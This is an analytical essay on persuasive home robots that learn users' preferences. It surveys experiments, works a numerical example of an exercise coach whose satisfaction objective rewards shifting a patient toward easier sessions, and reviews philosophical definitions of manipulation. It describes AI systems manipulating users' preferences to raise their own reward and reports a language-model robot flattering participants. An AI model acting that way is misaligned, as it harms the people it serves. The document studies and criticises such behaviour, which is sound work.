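# Designing persuasive robots that learn preferences without manipulating their users

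## Robots that learn what people want and try to change what they do

A socially assistive robot helps people by talking to them, prompting them and keeping them company rather than physically. Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2005), in *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*, proposed the term for machines that share features with two older groups: assistive robots, such as robotic wheelchairs and manipulator arms, which had mostly helped through physical contact, and socially interactive robots, which engage people for the sake of the interaction itself. A socially assistive robot interacts with a person to produce measurable progress, for instance in rehabilitation or learning. Feil-Seifer and Matarić had worked on recovery from stroke, where in one of the most effective therapies a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the affected limb, without touching them. They saw no reason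 why a robot could not do some of that coaching.

A persuasive robot is a robot designed to change a person's attitudes or behaviour through interaction. The term comes from *Persuasive Robotics*, Siegel's (2009) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a conference paper with the same main title, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) define persuasion loosely as an attempt to change another's beliefs or behaviour. The thesis uses a stricter definition, which separates persuasion from coercion by requiring that the person be aware of the attempt and able to decline. Most socially assistive robots are also persuasive robots, but some persuasive robots, such as one that sells clothes, are not assistive.

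Several such robots were in use, or close to it, in people's homes in 2026. ElliQ, Intuition Robotics' tabletop companion for older adults, is already in thousands of American homes. It starts conversations unprompted, learns personal details about its user, gives medication reminders and suggests wellness activities. The University of Texas Medical Branch is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with one for about eight weeks (UTMB, 2026). Stretch 4 is a plainer, wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory operates in a couple's apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. ABC News reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) that it rolls into the living room several times a day. It asks Brian Marquis, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video if he says yes. It also nudges him to eat lunch and drink water.

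The Familiar, a furry four-legged robot about the size of a small dog, is meant both to learn about a person and to change what that person does. It is a prototype, does not speak, and is due on sale in 2027. *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots with Familiar Machines & Magic* (Crowe, 2026) reports that its software interprets facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice, and that its personality develops through contact with its owner. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (Banino, 2026) adds that it learns the household's routines and moods, and that it will come over and invite someone who has been staring at a phone for too long to get up and move around.

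A coach or carer robot with no effect on behaviour would be of little use. Feil-Seifer and Matarić observed that a patient may not do a task even when a robot prompts them correctly. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of structured mental activities. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, which is more than caregivers usually achieve when they lead the therapy. But family members often had to help start the sessions, so people were still doing part of the persuading. *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World* reports a trial of 30 heart patients in which six of those without a robot dropped out, compared with four of those with one. The difference favours the robot but is small.

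Learning what a user likes is one way to make a robot coach more effective. In *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot*, Kaushik and Simmons (2026) showed older adults videos of a robot that commented on exercises more or less often. Some people may want frequent feedback and others may find it overwhelming, so a robot that had learned a user's preference could adjust how often it commented.

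### Preferences, reward functions and policies

Suppose a robot coaches someone at home after a hip operation. Each evening it suggests either the hard session the physiotherapist prescribed or an easy one. The user's preference is their ranking of the two, which may vary with time and context. They might prefer the hard session on Monday but the easy one after a bad night. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses "preference" more broadly, for any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike something, so habits and emotional reactions also count.

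Preference learning means estimating a person's preferences from choices, answers, corrections or other behaviour. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from what people do. If a user accepts most easy sessions and turns down most hard ones, the robot's software infers a preference for easy sessions. Stated preferences are those people report when asked. Neither is a safe guide. Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the phrasing of a question can sway the answer.

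Choices can mislead for other reasons. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative ones, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five factors that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Home exercise after hip surgery involves several of these. Most patients have never recovered from a hip operation before, the effort comes months before the benefit, and going along with whatever the robot suggests is a passive choice.

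People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, including how those may change. For example, the hip patient may want to keep wanting the hard session. The patient might accept losing that wish after a frank talk with the physiotherapist, but resent losing it after a week of soothing suggestions from a robot.

Engineers often represent preferences as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. If a user wants the hard session, that session gets the higher number. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour, assuming that the person acts rationally, or rationally with some random error. The robot's own objective is the quantity its software maximises, including any commercial aim that the maker built in. The user's reward function may be all, part or none of that objective.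 A policy is the rule by which a robot or a person chooses actions in each situation. Examples are "suggest the hard session every evening" and "suggest whichever session the user accepted more often last week".

### How learning a preference can change it

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot that learns preferences cannot be treated as a neutral measuring instrument. They start from current practice, in which social robots learn what users prefer by observing or asking, and developers use the results to tailor the robot's behaviour to the user. Anyone with access to a given robot's software can check this empirical premise.

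Franklin and Ashton also claim that the tailored behaviour changes what the user does. They expect robots to have more of this influence than recommender systems (the software that selects what people see online) or smart user interfaces because of embodiment, the robot's physical presence in the user's space. They argue that a body makes people respond to the robot's social influence as they do to one another's, and lets the robot collect richer data about intentions and emotions. This is also an empirical claim, and the experiments they cite for it include one in which people followed health instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet.

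Preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour can also come first and create a new preference. Franklin and Ashton take this idea from Ariely and Norton's *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences* (2008). Ariely and Norton hold that people often construct a preference on the spot, influenced by passing features of the situation. People do not notice that influence and attribute the resulting satisfaction to a stable taste of their own. Later choices may then build on this mistake.

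Franklin and colleagues add two more ways a preference can change. One is through the environment in which a person chooses, including what other people do and approve of. The other is through capability, since people on average prefer activities they find easier. All three could change the hip patient's preferences. A week of easy sessions may start a habit, the robot's suggestions may make easy sessions seem normal, and the hard session may become more unpleasant because the patient's muscles have done less work. Whether these effects occur, how strong they are, and how long they last would need to be tested.

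If all these premises hold, a robot that learns preferences and acts on them may change the preferences it is estimating. This step only combines the earlier claims, so it needs no experiment of its own. However, Franklin and Ashton vary in how strongly they word it. They first write that a robot "can" change human preference, later that it "can and will", and in their conclusion that any change in behaviour induced by a robot results in new preferences. The first version requires only that behaviour sometimes shapes preference, while the last requires that it always does.

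Finally, they write that a robot can manipulate people's preferences to suit its objective by making people more predictable, so that their wants and needs are easier to anticipate. An earlier paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), traces the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of recommender systems that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind in order to maximise its own reward. If policies that shift the user's preferences earn more reward, a search for the policy with the most reward will tend to find them, even if the system has no malice and no understanding of minds.

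That is a conceptual claim about optimisation, and it holds only if the objective scores higher once the person has changed and the software's training or planning takes that later score into account. Whether a particular robot meets both conditions is an empirical question, and Franklin and Ashton do not present a robot that does. The word "manipulate" also adds a moral judgement, because manipulation is wrongful influence, whereas influence is any difference, good or bad, that the robot makes to a person's behaviour or preferences.

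### The exercise coach in numbers

The hip patient's robot shows how these parts interact, using invented numbers that are deliberately simple. The programme lasts twelve weeks, or 84 evenings. The easy session does less for recovery than the hard one, and on the first day the user says they want the hard one. The maker profits when users are satisfied and use the robot often, so its engineers have given the robot the objective of earning points, one for each evening on which the user completes the suggested session and rates it well. The chance of earning a point depends on what the user currently wants.

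| | Robot suggests the hard session | Robot suggests the easy session |
|---|---|---|
| User wants the hard session | 70% | 50% |
| User wants the easy session | 30% | 90% |

If the robot suggests the easy session seven times in a row, a user who wanted the hard session comes to want the easy one. The user keeps wanting the hard session if the robot suggests only hard sessions or does nothing.

A success rate of 70% comes to about five evenings a week, which is realistic. *Feasibility and Patient Experience of a Home-Based Rehabilitation Program* describes a twelve-week programme for 30 people after hip replacement, with exercise videos on a tablet and a weekly call from a physiotherapist. The target was exercise on at least five days a week, and average adherence was 92%. The user in the example is therefore an ordinary motivated patient who can manage the prescribed plan.

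The maker's commercial interest is an assumption, and other companies describe theirs differently. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company behind the Familiar, told Banino that the company has "no business model that profits from your time and engagement". Even without a commercial interest, a coach answers to more than one party. Feil-Seifer and Matarić wrote of robots "serving many masters", meaning the user, the caretaker and the health or teaching staff, and the exercise coach also serves its maker.

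Suggesting the hard session every evening earns the robot an expected 84 × 0.7 = 58.8 points. Suggesting the easy session every evening earns an expected 72.8 points: 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 in the first week, while the user still wants the hard one, and 77 × 0.9 = 69.3 after that. The objective therefore favours the policy that changes the user by 14 points, although nobody at the company set out to make patients want less exercise. Software has to look ahead to find this advantage. A robot that counted only tonight's point would suggest the hard session to a user who wants it, because 70% is better than 50%.

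The user has also become more predictable. In the first week, software that forecasts a success after every hard suggestion is wrong on three evenings in ten. Once the preference has shifted, software that forecasts a success after every easy suggestion is wrong on one evening in ten. Here the user becomes easier both to predict and to satisfy, but one can happen without the other. A patient who had given up exercise altogether would be perfectly predictable but would earn the robot no points. Franklin and Ashton state their warning in terms of predictability, whereas this robot's objective rewards satisfaction.

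The maker's records show the success rate for easy sessions climbing from 50% to 90%, which looks like good personalisation. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a system learns and acts repeatedly, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned something about its users, the users have changed, or it has taught them to behave in a way that serves its objective. Asking the patient in week twelve would not settle this, because by then the patient would sincerely report a preference for the easy session, and stated and revealed preferences would agree. Only the patient's answer from the first day would point to a different preference. More data of the same kind cannot determine which of the two preferences the robot ought to serve. Franklin and Ashton meet the same difficulty with people whose preferences differ between contexts, and they leave open which preference should count as the "true"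 one.

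## Estimating how far the robot will change behaviour and preferences

The example assumes that the hip patient comes to want easy sessions after seven evenings. A developer with a real robot has to estimate how long such a change takes, which depends on how much the robot changes what a person does and how much the new behaviour then changes what the person wants. Researchers have run many experiments on the first effect, mostly with a few dozen people and for an hour or less. Nearly all the evidence on the second comes from psychology experiments without robots.

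A robot's influence is measured as a difference between groups, so its size depends on which groups the experimenter compares. An experiment can compare people who receive a robot's suggestion with people who receive none, people who get the same advice from a tablet, or people who meet a different version of the same robot. Only the comparison with no suggestion measures influence against the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The comparison with a tablet measures what the robot adds to software that may already be persuasive.

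### Requests, suggestions and orders

In the summer of 2008, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton had a humanoid robot ask visitors to Boston's Museum of Science for donations. Each visitor received five one-dollar bills for taking part and could give any amount or nothing. The robot described its own hardware and software and argued that technology is unevenly distributed around the world, then asked the visitor to put money in a box between them. Some visitors heard a recorded male voice and others a recorded female one, which was almost the only difference between the two versions of the robot.

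The comparison of voices involved 87 visitors. Most gave either nothing or all five dollars, so the researchers counted how many gave anything. CST Wiki's *Persuasive Robots*, a university summary of the experiment, reports that 83% donated when the robot had a female voice and 56% when it had a male one. Men accounted for most of the gap. They gave the female-voiced robot $2.78 on average and the male-voiced one $1.96, although the average amounts did not differ reliably. Siegel and colleagues also reported that people were more likely to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand.

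A developer can therefore change compliance a good deal by changing a robot's voice. We don't know how much the robot itself persuaded visitors, because none of them heard the same appeal from a person or a screen, or saw the donation box on its own. The direction of the voice effect may also differ elsewhere. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes newer experiments in which a robot's apparent gender mattered mainly to customers with a low sense of power. The robot whose influence the researchers then tried to reduce was the "male" one.

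In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of a suggestion against a proper baseline. Thirty people each played twenty rounds of a card game with three small snowman-shaped robots. In each round the player saw a word, such as "irony", and six whimsical drawings, picked the one that fitted best, and then had a chance to change the answer. Half of the players saw the robots' picks before giving their final answer, and half did not. In six of the rounds all three robots picked the same plausible card, always a different one from the player's. The robots said nothing in those rounds, so that the experiment would measure the influence of their choices alone.

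Over six rounds, players who could see the robots' cards switched to them 29% of the time. Players who could not see them made the same switch 6% of the time, because they changed their minds on their own. The difference of 23 percentage points is the estimate of the robots' influence, equal to between one and two rounds per player. The influence was uneven, since a third of the players who saw the robots' cards never switched.

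Compliance depended on how well the robots had done so far. Players who had switched and turned out to be right switched again in the next such round 55% of the time. Those who had switched and been wrong did so 29% of the time, about as often as players who had not switched in the first place, and more than half of the players whom the robots had misled never followed them again. In one round, where the word was "control", every player chose a hand holding a tornado and none switched. Salomons and colleagues conclude that most players showed informational conformity, treating the robots as a source of information on a question they were unsure about, rather than normative conformity, which is giving in to social pressure. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 63 players that was designed to distinguish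 the two and found both.

Earlier experiments with robots had found no conformity. They copied the work of the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give a plainly wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the actors in 37% of the rounds. When two research teams replaced the actors with robots, people kept to the right answer. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) reports that adults yielded to human peers on Asch's task but not to a group of small humanoid robots, while children aged seven to nine did yield to the robots.

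These results are consistent if a robot's suggestion influences people most when they do not know the answer themselves. The hip patient, who has never had to recover from an operation before, cannot easily tell whether tonight's session should be hard or easy. Players in the card game stopped following the robots because they saw the right answer at the end of every round. The patient would largely lack that check, because the harm from too many easy sessions might take months to show.

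A coach can also make its suggestions more or less forcefully. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested this with SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper. Participants worked on attention and memory tasks hard enough to make them want help. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Pepper was the experimenter and ran the session alone for half of them, while a human researcher was in charge for the other half and introduced Pepper as a helper. OpenGov Asia adds that everyone did three tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with Pepper fining them for wrong ones.

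The robot Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as an authority, and rewards worked better than fines. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports 32 participants aged 18 to 41, with 16 for each of the robot's roles. As a helper, Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women. As an authority, it persuaded about 25% of the men and 45% of the women. That gap is based on very few people, and Saunderson called his own explanation of it "a bit speculative".

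One possible cause is reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. Saunderson and Nejat mention threatened autonomy as an explanation, but they also suggest that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority or may have found its behaviour domineering. Their experiment does not separate these three explanations. One player in the card game reported changing answers once or twice to go against the robots "because I was feeling manipulated", which is a clearer case of reactance but only an anecdote.

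Reactance matters for estimation because it reverses the direction of the robot's influence. Suppose the coach firmly tells ten patients to do the hard session. Four do it who would otherwise have done the easy one, and two skip a session they would otherwise have done. The average shows a gain of two sessions and hides the two patients who did less because of the robot. A gentle robot can also have a strong influence. Saunderson told Popular Science that the most effective appeals in an earlier experiment were emotional, such as a robot saying it would be happy if the person followed its suggestion. These appeals worked even on participants who knew that the robot had no such feelings.

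### What the body adds

The longest experiment on embodiment that Franklin and Ashton cite, *Robots at Home* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2008), took place in people's homes. Kidd and Breazeal built a weight-loss coach called Autom, a kitchen-counter robot with a touch screen and a moving head and eyes. Once or twice a day, it spent about five minutes asking what its user had eaten and how much they had exercised, made small talk, and offered advice.

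Autom, which was in people's homes well before large language models, also monitored its relationship with its user. Each day it asked two of eight questions from a questionnaire that therapists use to measure trust and a sense of shared goals. From the ninth day, its software compared the average answer over the latest four days with the average over the four days before. If the score had dropped by more than 25 points on a 600-point scale, Autom stopped its usual short exchanges and began to talk about the relationship itself, to try to improve the user's attitude.

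Forty-five people who were trying to lose weight, with an average age of 50, took part. A third used the robot, a third used a computer with the same software and touch screen, and a third kept a paper log. After four weeks they could stop or continue for another two. People used the robot for 50.6 days on average, with some continuing after the six weeks were over, compared with 36.2 days for the computer and 26.7 for the paper log. According to the abstract, people kept records nearly twice as long with the robot as with the other methods. This is right for the paper log, but people used the robot only 40% longer than the computer. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the statistical test covers only 33 of the 45 people.

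Weight loss was almost the same in all three groups: 2.2% of body weight with the robot, 2.0% with the computer and 2.4% with paper. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they expected longer use to affect weight only over a much longer period. The robot changed how long people kept records, but we don't know whether that would have helped them. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's body, because the computer had no eyes and didn't speak. A talking computer might have narrowed the gap in how long people kept records.

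*People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions* (Mann, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015) compared a robot with a tablet among 65 people from the general population, who each used one of the two. The device asked about their health, gave them some simple physical tests and led a relaxation exercise. People spoke and smiled more with the robot, trusted it more and were keener to meet it again. They were also more likely to do the relaxation exercise. That is the measure closest to what a home coach does, but it was one exercise in one meeting, and relaxing is easier than a hard exercise session after a hip replacement.

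Other comparisons have found less of an effect from a physical body. *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) described the evidence that people respond differently to robots and on-screen agents as sparse. The evidence has grown since then, and *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) surveys it. It cites a review of 65 studies in which a physical body generally improved people's impressions of an agent and sometimes their performance on a task. It also cites an experiment that found no difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. In research with children, a body made no difference to how attractive or involving they found the agent, though they enjoyed the physical robot more when it gestured.

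Even in the studies with no difference in trust, some results suggest that one develops later. In the comparison with a virtual agent, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In the comparison with a speaker, people were more willing to keep using the robot after it had failed. Andriella and colleagues also describe a tutoring experiment in which pupils learned more from a robot that adapted to them than from the same adaptive tutoring delivered by voice alone or on a screen. They conclude that a body amplifies an agent's social and emotional effects.

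That conclusion is stronger than the evidence they list. Giving an agent a body usually makes people like it more, and in some experiments it makes them do more of what the agent asks. The effect on trust is inconsistent. A developer of the exercise coach could reasonably expect patients to keep a robot switched on for longer than an app. It is less certain that they would accept more of its suggestions, and a developer with figures for an app could not simply scale them up for the robot.

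### Robots that compose their own arguments

The robots described so far followed scripts or, in the decisive rounds of the card game, kept quiet. A generative social robot gets its words from a large language model, so it can answer an objection or try another argument. Its influence is harder to estimate because what it says varies from person to person.

In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with a Pepper robot that used a version of GPT-4. Twelve people divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, then 20 school lessons among five subjects, then 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, Pepper argued for whichever option had received least, and the person could question it before deciding again. People shifted towards the option Pepper argued for in 22 of 36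 attempts, and on average that option gained 32%. Pepper succeeded with nine of the twelve people on food, seven on lessons and six on charities.

Those rates are high, but Pepper's requests were modest. With the charities, it always asked people to shift 10 francs out of 100. Every participant also heard Pepper argue, so the pilot has no baseline like the 6% of card players who changed their answers unprompted. Some of the 22 changes might have happened anyway when people reconsidered their figures.

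The model's instructions were to keep arguing its case without compromise, but it did not follow them reliably. In one conversation Pepper persisted after two clear refusals, while in two others it gave up even though the participant had asked for its opinion. It complimented people throughout, whether or not they did what it suggested. A developer who tested one conversation, or even ten, might not see the robot at its most insistent.

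People were also poor judges of whether Pepper had influenced them. Two of the twelve said afterwards that it had not been persuasive at all, but one of these two had followed all three of its suggestions. This is a reason for caution about studies that measure only how persuasive a message seems. *Never say never* (2026), whose subject is close to the exercise coach, is one such study. Its online survey examines how people perceive messages that ChatGPT wrote to persuade patients to attend physiotherapy. Perceived persuasiveness may help a developer choose between two wordings, but it does not measure attendance.

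*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model to explain where such influence comes from. Developers cannot dictate each sentence a language model produces, but they can control what information it has. The theory therefore starts with what the agent knows about its own role and personality (self-knowledge), the person it is talking to (user-knowledge), and the topic and situation (context-knowledge). According to the theory, this knowledge shapes what the agent says and how it says it, which affects what the person thinks of the message and of the agent. These two attitudes together determine whether the person's feelings, beliefs or behaviour change.

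A preliminary online experiment tested part of this chain. In it, 113 people discussed decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment with a chat agent based on GPT-4. The experimenters varied what the agent knew and measured how far people moved resources towards its recommendation. Knowing about the user and knowing about the context each made the agent more persuasive, mainly because people thought better of the agent and then of its message. Giving it an assertive, outgoing personality had no significant effect, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. When the agent didn't know the context, it sometimes made up its recommendations.

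The evaluation involved no robot, and it did not measure the middle of the chain, the agent's persuasive behaviour, because researchers do not yet have a reliable way to do so. It is still directly relevant to robots that learn preferences, because a home robot would gather much the same user-knowledge in normal use. In the experiment, this included transcripts of the person's earlier conversations and a measure of how readily that person conforms to others. If the result holds for robots, the exercise coach would be more persuasive in week eight than in week one, with no change to its software, so a measurement from the first week would underestimate its later effect.

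### Whether choices change preferences

Even if the coach gets its user to do mostly easy sessions, Franklin and Ashton's argument also requires that doing easy sessions leads the user to prefer them. They cite a range of robot experiments as evidence that robots can influence behaviour, but only one article, by Ariely and Norton, for the idea that behaviour can create a preference. That article, on preferences that people construct on the spot, belongs to a long line of psychological research, part of which has since come under serious criticism.

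The classic demonstration is the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives.

Two theories explain it as a real change of preference. According to cognitive dissonance theory, giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by deciding it was not so good after all. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, as they would to work out what somebody else likes. Self-perception theory is closer to Ariely and Norton's account.

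In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the gap could widen even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings measure preferences imperfectly and a choice reveals something the rating missed. For example, the hip patient might happen to rate cycling and step-ups at 6 out of 10 each, despite liking cycling a little more. Over many ratings, cycling would average 6.5 and step-ups 5.5.

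Suppose the patient, who does like cycling more, picks it 80% of the time. Their second ratings will on average be close to the true values, 6.5 for cycling and 5.5 for step-ups. Whichever exercise they picked, cycling has then gained half a point and step-ups have lost half a point. The spread, which is the change in the chosen exercise's rating minus the change in the rejected one's, is +1 if they picked cycling and −1 if they picked step-ups. The average is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) = 0.6, so an experimenter would see the predicted effect even though the patient's preferences had not changed.

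One remedy is to add a group who rate everything twice before choosing. Their choices cannot have affected their earlier ratings, so any spread in this group is an artefact. In the invented example, this spread would again be 0.6. If patients who chose after the first rating but before the second showed a spread of 0.9, only the extra 0.3 would be evidence that choosing had changed what they liked.

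Chen and Risen supported their criticism with a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as a general result, although a restricted version of it holds. The problem with the older experiments remains, because the arithmetic above does not depend on a general theorem. Without a suitable control group, an experiment still cannot distinguish a preference that the choice changed from one that it merely revealed.

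More convincing evidence comes from experiments in which the choice could not have revealed an existing preference. Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that spreading also appears in blind choices, where people pick between options without knowing which is which. Experiments on choice blindness support the same conclusion. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected, and people later tend to favour the option they believe they chose. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) also addresses the criticism and reaches the conclusion in its title.

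However, Alós-Ferrer and Granic's *Does choice change preferences* found no support for the idea that choosing something makes people want it more. Its large online experiment used lotteries with real money at stake and in effect randomised which one people chose at first, without deceiving them. Lotteries may be an unfavourable case for finding the effect, because the odds and prizes are stated in full and leave people little to construct on the spot. How much a person enjoys an exercise session is far vaguer. Even so, the result rules out an effect that follows every choice.

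Franklin and Ashton's strongest claim, that any change in behaviour a robot induces results in new preferences, therefore lacks support. Their weaker claim, that a robot can change preferences by changing behaviour, is plausible. Experiments that deal with the artefact suggest that choosing sometimes shifts what people like, at least when they believe the choice was their own. A patient who does an easy session because the robot put it on the screen may attribute the decision to the robot and conclude nothing about their own tastes. If so, a robot that hides its influence would change preferences more than one that is open about it, but the experiments described here did not test this.

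The little evidence from robots themselves agrees with the weaker statement. In their pilot with Pepper, Vonschallen and colleagues asked people about charities, schooling and nutrition before and after the conversations. Decisions changed in most cases, but the pilot found no sign that broader attitudes did. It had only twelve people and a single session, so it could easily have missed a small or slow change. It does at least show that developers can't infer a change in preference from a change in behaviour alone.

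The free-choice research also concerns the wrong mechanism for much of what a coach does. It deals with single choices, usually between things a person likes about equally. The hip patient would do the same kind of session night after night, and might come to prefer it through habit, or because weaker muscles had made the alternative harder. Neither process requires the patient to be mistaken about why they made a choice. Both could be stronger than the effect of choosing, and researchers cannot detect either in an hour-long laboratory session.

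### From one session to twelve weeks

Some of these findings are useful for developing a robot that will spend months in a home. Small changes in presentation, such as giving the robot a different voice or introducing it in a different role, can alter compliance by 20 percentage points or more, so a developer who makes such a change should not rely on earlier measurements of the robot's influence. People are easier to sway when they are unsure of the answer, and they follow a robot less after seeing it make a mistake. Both patterns plausibly hold outside the laboratory, although their strength will vary.

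The percentages do not carry over to a hip-rehabilitation coach. Most participants were also unlike the people who would use one. The card players averaged 27 years old, and the people who talked to the generative Pepper averaged 29. The larger problem is that the robot's influence could grow or shrink over time. In the pilot, participants' agreement that they trusted the robot more after the interaction rose from 4.2 out of 7 after the first conversation to 5.3 after the third, and a robot that learns about its user gains material for better arguments. But novelty wears off, and a robot that talks every day has many more chances to be wrong. A developer cannot tell from an hour's session which effects will be stronger in week ten.

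The exercise coach example shows why the missing figures matter. When the shift took seven evenings, the robot earned 72.8 points by suggesting only easy sessions and 58.8 by suggesting only hard ones. If the shift takes *k* evenings instead, the easy policy earns 0.5*k* + 0.9(84 − *k*), or 75.6 − 0.4*k*. This is more than 58.8 whenever *k* is below 42, so the robot's objective rewards changing the user if the change takes less than six weeks. Kidd and Breazeal ran their experiment for six weeks, but they did not set out to measure whether people's preferences about food or exercise had changed.

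The shift may also happen in only some users. Suppose it takes seven evenings in a proportion *p* of them and never happens in the rest, who keep completing half of their easy sessions. The easy policy then earns 42 + 30.8*p* on average, which exceeds 58.8 only if *p* is above about 55%. A developer might therefore feel safe with evidence that most users keep their preferences.

That would be a mistake if the robot also learns. Suppose a coach suggests easy sessions to every user for a week, correctly works out who has shifted, and goes back to hard sessions with everyone who has not. It earns 3.5 points per user in the first week. After that it earns 69.3 from each user who has shifted and 77 × 0.7 = 53.9 from each user who has not, for an average total of 57.4 + 15.4*p*. This beats 58.8 when *p* exceeds one in eleven, which is fewer than three people in a trial with 30 patients. A real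 robot would need longer than a week to be sure and would sometimes guess wrong, which would raise the threshold somewhat. But a robot that learns loses little when an attempt fails, because it can go back to hard sessions, so the objective can reward trying to change everyone even when it works on very few.

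## Deciding which influence is assistance and which is manipulation

The coach does not necessarily wrong its users just because its objective rewards it for changing them. Physiotherapists also try to change what patients do and want, and patients go to them for that reason. Manipulation is wrongful influence, so a development team needs to know which features make influence wrongful. The philosopher Allen Wood argues that these features should be objective facts about the situation, because otherwise people who call an act manipulative are only expressing disapproval of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes his argument and surveys the features philosophers have proposed, each of which has trouble with some cases.

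### Interests, secrecy and reasoning

One proposal is to judge influence by whose interests it serves. Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives rather than the users' own considered interests. Their rehabilitation example, which is close to the exercise coach, is a robot that keeps to what the patient finds comfortable and avoids harder work the patient needs, so that engagement and acceptance stay high. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, part of a guide to values in human-robot interaction, records a common worry that robots will promote products or behaviour that serve their manufacturer.

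This criterion doesn't work well for influence that benefits the person. A surgeon who thinks a patient should have an operation can say that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients then agree. Even if the surgeon is right about the operation, this choice of words can seem manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Self-interest can also be innocent. A physiotherapist who recommends another paid appointment gains from the advice, but the patient may still need it.

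Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers the surgeon's choice of words if the patient doesn't notice its effect. It also explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people can't examine or resist an influence they don't notice. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are difficult cases for this definition, because people commonly call them manipulative although the target can hardly miss them. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar do not require manipulation to be hidden. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) agree with Benn and Lazar, and add that someone can be aware of an influence, know how it works, and still be its victim.

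Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, lean towards counting only covert influence as manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it, and coercion otherwise. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone with a single acceptable choice. A patient who resents the robot's sad face but can turn the robot off has not assented and still has more than one acceptable choice, so this open pressure fits none of the three categories.

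It is also unclear what a manipulator has to hide. The hip patient may know that the coach personalises its suggestions but not that satisfaction scores drive them. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, such as Radim Belohrad, say that manipulators hide their real intentions, though the influence may be visible. This view fits a coach better because all its suggestions appear on a screen.

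The idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning is harder to pin down. A strict definition includes only influence that never reaches conscious thought, such as a subliminal advertisement that worked as well as people imagine, so it excludes guilt trips and emotional blackmail. A loose definition includes everything except argument, even graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Under later versions, influence is manipulative if it makes a person's reasoning worse. In 1996 Robert Noggle listed some ways this can happen: a false belief, too much attention to something of little relevance, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation.

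Other accounts focus on pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor, without being convinced that it is the best choice. A robot that looks sad when its user stops exercising applies the same pressure, but it isn't upset. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to emotions the persuader does not share. That rule seems too strict for robots, because it would forbid every emotional appeal they make, including a cheerful face at the end of a hard session.

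### Whether the user would permit the change

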